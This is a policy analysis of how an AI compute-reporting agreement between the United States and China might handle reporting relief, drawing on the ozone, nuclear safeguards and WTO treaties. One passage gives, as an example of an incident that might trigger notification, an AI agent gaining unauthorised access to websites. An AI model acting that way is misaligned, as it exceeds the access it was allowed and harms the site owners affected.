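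Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI". Both base the wider relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Neither document mentions declarations of chips or training runs, or different duties for a developing country.

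On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted a US-China relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between them.

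Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ found no details of their content, timing or application. In Global Times' more cautious account, Xi wanted stronger communication and coordination on safety risks, and AI that stays under human control. It is unconfirmed whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue that month.

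The incident channel could be the first test of what each side will disclose. Triolo suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country might trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The governments would still have to agree on a threshold for notification. Triolo also said that whether the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information, which concerns both governments.

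Judging by these statements, the United States would reject a Chinese claim to relief based on development status. It would probably be more receptive to a security exception, because it would want one for itself.

### Participation against reciprocity

The best argument for relief is that an incomplete declaration from China may be worth more than none. An agreement without China would leave out the main rival of the United States, and American companies would resist limits that their Chinese competitors did not share. The Paris Agreement offers some support for this argument, since China accepted the common reporting system when it included flexibility, and its emissions data then became more up to date. Relief might likewise bring China into an AI agreement on terms that other governments could tighten later.

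Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, said that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the present US-China relationship can support. He pointed out that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. In his view, talks could still build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

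But Paris depends much less on any one participant than an AI agreement between two powers would. The other members of Paris kept reporting after the United States gave notice that it would leave. A two-power agreement would end if either left, and each would stay only as long as it believed the other was complying. Harack and colleagues note that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. Reporting relief that persuaded China to sign could therefore give the United States a reason to refuse, because China's compliance would be harder to verify.

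The United States could demand the same relief. If a reciprocal clause let both countries leave 0.2% of their chips undeclared, the United States could omit about five times as many chips as China, so China might regret having asked for the clause.

If both countries withheld the locations of their data centres, the effect could be the opposite. American companies announce many of their data centres to investors and local officials, and journalists write about them. China would probably still learn a lot about American sites, while the United States would learn less about Chinese ones.

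The trade deal of September 2026 suggests that the American and Chinese governments prefer matching concessions. Each agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods, although they do not sell each other equal amounts. By analogy, if negotiators could not agree on a full chip register, they would be more likely to settle for a short list of identical duties than a long list with exemptions for China. Each side might, for example, declare only clusters above 10,000 chips. China could also accept the same reporting duties as the United States and seek a different concession, such as looser export controls.

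Encouraging participation would matter more in an agreement open to many states. A small country with a few hundred chips could receive generous reporting relief without giving the United States or China a reason to leave. If China or a Gulf state with 150,000 advanced chips could use the same clause, the United States would have to decide whether it could accept what they might leave out of their reports.

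## How other treaties grant reporting relief, and terms for AI

The Paris flexibility clause contains no measure of size, but some other treaties do. Under agreements on ozone, nuclear material and trade, a country's duties depend partly on how much it consumes, holds or trades, and outsiders usually have some say in whether it gets relief.

| Arrangement | What earns lighter duties | Who decides | When they end |
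|---|---|---|---|
| Paris flexibility | Developing-country status and limited capacity | The country itself | No fixed date |
| Montreal Protocol, Article 5 | Developing-country status and low consumption per person | The other parties, from reported data | On dates in the treaty |
| Small quantities protocol (nuclear) | Little nuclear material, and none in a facility | The state and the inspectorate, using fixed limits | When the state outgrows the limits or, since 2005, decides to build a facility |
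| Trade Facilitation Agreement | Developing-country status | The country at first, then a committee and experts | On dates the country has announced |
| Trade policy reviews | A small share of world trade | Nobody, because the ranking is automatic | When the country's share grows |

### Ozone: later limits but yearly data

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It gave developing countries more time, on conditions set out in *Article 5* by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the first controlled chemicals could delay the first cuts by ten years, provided its consumption stayed below that level.

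Chemicals controlled later have their own timetables. For hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants, developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2013 and cut it to 32.5% of the baseline in 2025. They must end it in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing old equipment. The treaty fixes these dates, whereas under the Paris Agreement a country estimates when it will be ready.

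Data reporting has no similar delay. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7*, every party must report its production, imports and exports each year, within nine months of the year's end. A country without baseline records may send its best estimate, and developing countries use later baseline years for one group of chemicals. In 1991 governments also let developing countries with low consumption meet the duty to report 1986 figures by accepting the secretariat's estimate, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision III/7*.

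Montreal therefore relaxed the limits on chemicals but kept the reporting requirements. Paris lets countries choose their own targets and relaxes some of what they must report. The ozone negotiators had little choice but to require consumption figures, because without them nobody can tell whether a country is below 0.3 kilograms.

Governments applied the test. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision III/3* records that in 1991 the treaty's Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments, temporarily put Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) outside Article 5. Two years later the parties restored Malta and Bahrain based on new figures. *Decision V/4*, on the UN treaty website InforMEA, shows that they left out Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE for consuming too much. Under the Paris Agreement, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Singapore and South Korea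 could plausibly claim flexibility.

Only countries with a temporary classification could lose their relief by failing to report. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*, adopted in 1994, the secretariat could place a developing country with incomplete data under Article 5 for two years. After that, the country had to report to keep the status, but it could get up to two more years if it had asked the treaty's committees for help. Once the treaty's fund had approved a country's national programme and support for its ozone office, the country had one year to report its baseline data. If it missed that deadline, it would lose the status unless governments decided otherwise, and the fund would approve no new projects for it while it was outside Article 5.

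Governments were gentler in practice. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/17* noted in 2003 that Cambodia, Nauru, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Suriname had reported, which allowed the secretariat to remove their "temporary" label. Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe and Somalia had still reported nothing, although all four had received help with collecting data. The parties declared these four in non-compliance and urged them to work with UN agencies, but did not take away their status.

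Established developing countries face no such threat. If they miss the deadline they fall into non-compliance, as rich countries do. This happened in 2025 to Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe, which had not sent their 2024 data by the end of October, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Four late reports among 198 parties is a much better record than the first Paris reports had. Much of the difference is probably because ozone reports take less work. They cover a short list of manufactured chemicals, while a greenhouse gas inventory covers a whole economy. AI chips are more like the chemicals, because a few companies make them and customs officers can count them.

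The one weak part of the ozone test is the term "developing country". InforMEA's *Decision IV/7* records that in 1992 the parties noted a recommendation to adopt no criteria for the term and to consider each application separately. Georgia, South Africa and several other countries later applied for developing-country status, and Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia asked to give it up, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Definitions and classification*.

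In 2023 the United States proposed that the parties reclassify China as developed. The US Senate had required the State Department to make such a request when it ratified an amendment to the Protocol in 2022, according to *Forcing the UN's Hand on China* (2024), a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group that opposes China's status. China asked for the item to be removed from the agenda. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau argued that only a country itself may propose its reclassification, while Australia and Canada defended the United States' right to raise the matter. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023) says that delegates left the item in brackets pending informal talks, and that some expected it to stay "parked" for a long time. Once a large country has developing-country status, other governments are unlikely to remove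 it against that country's will.

Article 5 also contains a procedure for claims of limited capacity. A developing country may notify the secretariat if it has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot meet a limit because promised money or technology did not arrive. The other parties, rather than the country itself, then decide what to do at their next meeting, and nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime.

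### Nuclear material: relief for small holders

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons accept comprehensive safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations. A state with very little material can add a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of these duties.

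UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, sets out the limits. A state may hold no more than 10 tonnes of natural uranium, for example, and 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium together. Enriched uranium counts towards that kilogram according to its enrichment, *e*, the share that consists of the isotope useful for bombs:

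amount counted = weight × *e*, if *e* is at least 20%

amount counted = weight × 5*e*², if *e* is lower

A state could therefore hold 5 kilograms of uranium at 20% enrichment or 125 kilograms at 4%, a typical level for power-station fuel. The limit under the relief is lower for material closer to weapons grade.

The original protocol of 1974 suspended most reporting and all inspections. A state did not have to file an initial list of its material, so the IAEA had nothing to verify. The state kept this relief until it exceeded the limits or put nuclear material into a facility. It had to tell the IAEA about a new facility only six months before the material went in.

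Saudi Arabia used these terms while it built a research reactor in Riyadh and planned a larger nuclear industry. It still qualified because the reactor had no fuel. VOA reported that the kingdom also wanted to enrich uranium, and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said for years that it would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did. The relief depended only on nuclear material and facilities, so the plans and the statement did not affect it.

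The IAEA spent years asking Saudi Arabia to accept full safeguards. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called small quantities protocols a "weakness" and urged dozens of states to amend or abandon theirs, according to Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023). The Saudi energy minister announced in September 2023 that the country would give up its protocol. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Saudi Arabia made the formal request in July 2024 and that the minister told the IAEA he expected the change to take effect by the end of that year. UNIDIR lists the protocol as rescinded in 2024.

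By then the relief was close to ending anyway, because fuelling the reactor would have voided it. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, noted that the minister's 2023 announcement did not mention the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that allows more intrusive inspections.

The IAEA's board had already closed this gap for new protocols in 2005. Under the revised text, a state must declare what nuclear material it has, even if it has none, and inspectors may check the declaration. The relief ends as soon as the state decides to build a nuclear facility. But each state with an old protocol had to agree to the change. Saudi Arabia never agreed and eventually gave up its protocol altogether, and Yemen still has the 1974 version.

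For states under full safeguards, the IAEA bases how often it checks a material on how quickly the state could turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. Its timeliness goals, defined in the agency's Safeguards Glossary, are the maximum times inspectors should take to detect that material is missing.

| Material | Time needed to convert it | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fresh | Days to weeks | One month |
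| The same materials in used reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Three to twelve months | One year |

The goals guide inspectors' planning and are not deadlines for states. The IAEA can relax them for a country where it has found no sign of undeclared material. The Paris Agreement has no comparable goals, because a two-year lag in emissions data does not give a country time to do something irreversible.

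### Trade: chosen delays and automatic frequency

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Trade Facilitation Agreement, which obliges members to simplify customs procedures, is closer to the Paris Agreement. Each developing country decides for itself which provisions it will apply at once, which it will apply later, and which it will apply later with outside help. It must announce dates for the two delayed groups.

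A developing country that cannot meet a deadline can automatically have up to 18 more months, but must ask a WTO committee for anything longer. If it still lacks the capacity to apply a provision that depends on outside help, the committee appoints five independent experts, who have 120 days to examine the case and make a recommendation. A country can therefore start a delay on its own judgement but cannot prolong it indefinitely that way. These delays apply to customs reforms, so they are a precedent more for the procedure than for relief from reporting.

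The WTO also reviews its members' trade policies, and it reviews those with a larger share of world trade more often. The four largest traders, counting the European Union as one, face a review every three years, the next sixteen every five years and most others every seven. China is among the top four, although it calls itself a developing country. Its 2025 promise to seek no new special treatment at the WTO doesn't affect how often it is reviewed, because the schedule never depended on development status.

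### What these treaties ask of the strongest states

Nuclear safeguards place greater obligations on states that hold more material, but this rule does not extend to the states with the most dangerous material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, including the United States and China, to accept comprehensive safeguards. Their voluntary agreements cover only the civilian sites they choose to offer. Trade policy reviews do cover the largest states, but governments may not use them to enforce trade rules.

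The Montreal Protocol requires every party to report and to meet binding limits, probably because few governments regarded information about refrigerants as a military secret. An AI agreement would have to impose the heaviest reporting duties on the two states with the most to hide, and none of these treaties has done that for a technology of similar military value. New START did impose equal declarations and inspections on two nuclear powers, but it covered weapons they had already built.

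### Relief only below a compute threshold

An agreement could reserve reporting relief for states whose total stock of chips is below a fixed limit, such as 1,000 standard chips. This would keep a frontier AI power from using a clause meant for small states, and nobody would have to judge a country's capacity or define "developing". With 1,000 chips, a developer would need about 289 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too long to make economic sense.

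The limit should apply to computing power instead of the number of chips, much as the nuclear formula weights uranium by enrichment.

The main drawback is a loophole for groups of states. If ten countries each rented 1,000 chips to one company, the company could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, provided it could train across all the sites at once. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will eventually be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification would have to include small data centres as well as large ones. To close the loophole, the agreement could withdraw relief for any chips whose user also controls chips elsewhere, but small states would then have to know who their customers are.

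Saudi Arabia's case suggests that the relief should end when a state approves a data centre that would take it over the limit, rather than once the chips are running. Inspectors could then watch the construction. Negotiators would also need a way to lower the limit for every state at once as training methods improve, so they don't have to amend each state's terms separately, as the IAEA did.

States just above the limit would object the most. A Gulf government or India could complain that the rule favours countries without an AI industry and makes it costly to start one.

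### No relief for chip counts and large runs

An AI agreement could require every state, however small, to declare its total number of chips and any training run above the threshold. The revised small quantities protocol sets a precedent by requiring a declaration even from a state with no nuclear material. A small state would still be excused from more detailed requirements, such as listing serial numbers and filing frequent updates.

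This rule would remove the most harmful reliefs, including a late starting date for the register and the omission of a chip type. It would also reduce secrecy, so the objectors would include the armed forces and intelligence agencies of China and the United States, companies that do not want rivals to know when their training runs happen, and anyone who owns smuggled chips.

Confidential filing would meet part of the objection. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 nuclear verification tools for use on AI, including the itemised list of material that each nuclear facility sends to the IAEA. The AI version would list all the hardware in a data centre, and the operator would send it privately to a central authority. Krawec rates the idea as sound but hard to carry out soon, because no authority has the power to demand such lists.

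### End dates and outside review

A state that lacks records could name a date by which it will supply them, and the relief would expire on that date. This rule would prevent undated plans, like those in China's climate report, from appearing in AI reports. But a date chosen in advance may prove wrong, which would put a poor country in breach through no fault of its own. Developing countries would also object that their progress depends on aid, as Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol acknowledges.

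The WTO's automatic 18-month extension would be too long for AI. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training runs would become about 11 times bigger in that time. An AI agreement could allow a single extension of, say, three months and require a decision by other governments for anything longer.

That decision would require somebody to examine the claim, which paragraph 6 of the Paris rulebook prohibits. If independent experts examined it, a state could no longer cite weak capacity to hide a site it could easily have listed. But review is slow. The WTO committee has up to 60 days to appoint its experts, who then have another 120 to report. In those 180 days, 10,000 standard chips could complete six runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. A state should therefore still have to report large clusters while the experts work, even though the Montreal and WTO procedures protect a country during that period.

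China and many other developing countries would probably resist such a review because they secured the opposite rule in Paris. Governments may also be slow to act on what experts find. In 2023, parties to the ozone treaty warned North Korea that they would consider measures if it did not return to compliance with its limits, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). The Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* shows that the committee was still dealing with North Korea's non-compliance in 2025.

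### Inspection in place of missing paperwork

If a state says it has no records of its chips, inspectors could count them. The revised small quantities protocol works partly in this way, since a state with little nuclear material reports less but must admit inspectors to check its initial declaration. For AI, requiring inspections in exchange for lighter reporting would also discourage states from falsely claiming to lack records, because a state that merely finds reporting inconvenient would probably prefer to fill in the forms. Letting inspectors in would cause little loss to a state that really lacks the records.

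Inspecting large sites would require many staff. Instruments such as power meters could reduce the work but are not yet precise enough for low thresholds. Even good instruments may reveal a problem without identifying its source. Ozone experts found a considerable gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product, and the amount in the atmosphere, but a global total does not show which country is responsible.

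Another aid, which Krawec considers much easier to set up, is a public database of company announcements, news reports, patents and shipping records, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. Independent researchers could run it without any state's consent. It would help inspectors decide where to look but could not replace a count.

Armed forces and companies that fear espionage would object most strongly to inspections. A government that withholds a site's location for security reasons would gain nothing from an offer to send inspectors there.

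### Paid technical help

When a state wants to report but has nobody to do it, money can solve the problem. The parties to the ozone treaty approved a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026 to help developing countries meet their obligations, mostly by replacing chemicals. A fund for AI reporting could be far smaller, since it would pay only for registers, training and perhaps some instruments. UNIDIR suggests a similar fund through which richer Middle Eastern countries would help poorer ones pay for full nuclear safeguards.

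Money may not be enough, since the four countries that reported no ozone data had received help. Donors could pay in stages, as each part of the register arrives. They might disagree about who owes what. When the ozone parties agreed on their budget in 2023, Russia and four other countries said they regarded contributions as voluntary, and the meeting deleted a paragraph about unpaid contributions. The US Congress would almost certainly refuse to pay for China's reporting, and China does not need the money.

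### Reports more frequent than training runs

The IAEA's timeliness goals suggest a simple rule for AI: a state should report at intervals shorter than the time its chips need to complete a run above the threshold. For a cluster of *N* standard chips and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP,

days needed ≈ 289,000 ÷ *N*

Monthly reports would be frequent enough for a cluster of up to about 9,600 chips, and weekly reports for one of up to about 41,000. A run on 100,000 chips would take only three days, so no practical reporting schedule would be frequent enough. Developers would have to give notice before each run, and instruments would have to record what the chips did between notices.

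Frequent reports would prevent a developer from starting and finishing a run unnoticed between two declarations. They would also create a lot of work for operators and inspectors, and reveal the pace of a company's research. Frontier developers would therefore object more than small states, which could be allowed to report less often. Krawec describes a voluntary scheme in which some countries already send the IAEA nuclear information quarterly or monthly, instead of in the yearly reports that the Additional Protocol requires. A voluntary scheme for AI would be easier to start, but a state with something to hide could stay out.

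### A small cluster and a frontier AI power

The terms would have very different effects on a developing country with 600 standard chips, divided between a university and a telecoms company, and on a frontier AI power with 2.8 million, the median estimate for China.

| Term | State with 600 chips | Frontier AI power |
|---|---|---|
| Relief below 1,000 chips | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| Chip count | One national total | Every chip, by type and location |
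| Large training runs | Needs about 16 months to reach the threshold | Declares each run before it starts |
| End date | Relief lasts until the state decides to expand | A few months to trace small owners' chips |
| Outside review | A check that the total is below the limit | Experts examine any request for more time |
| Inspection | An occasional visit | Counts at the largest sites first, instruments later |
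| Paid help | A fund pays for the register | Pays for itself |
| Reporting interval | Once a year | Monthly or weekly for smaller clusters, continuous records at the largest |

The small state has little reason to object, because its duties are lighter than those the Paris rules place on most developing countries, and it does not have to claim that it lacks capacity. If it later approved a data centre with 5,000 chips, its relief would end before construction began. Those chips could reach the threshold in 58 days, so the state would start filing monthly reports once they were installed.

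The frontier AI power gets almost no relief. Its best claim is for time to find chips held by small firms and universities, which would be tolerable as long as inspectors could count the large clusters immediately. It could not use development status to ask for more. China might accept this if the United States had the same duties, since the terms don't mention either country's wealth. It might still refuse, because it would lose a form of relief that it values in climate talks and get nothing in return. Negotiators could follow the Montreal approach and compensate China with something other than permission to report incomplete data. But a later date for limits on training, the closest equivalent to the ozone delay, would let China train models that American companies could not, so the United States would probably not agree.

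Secrecy would remain the hardest problem, because a frontier AI power could meet every other term and still refuse to list its military sites. One possible compromise would let each side keep up to about 1,070 chips undeclared, the fixed limit that would keep them below the threshold. Military planners would probably want many more than that. The two governments would still have to agree on how to inspect any larger secret site.
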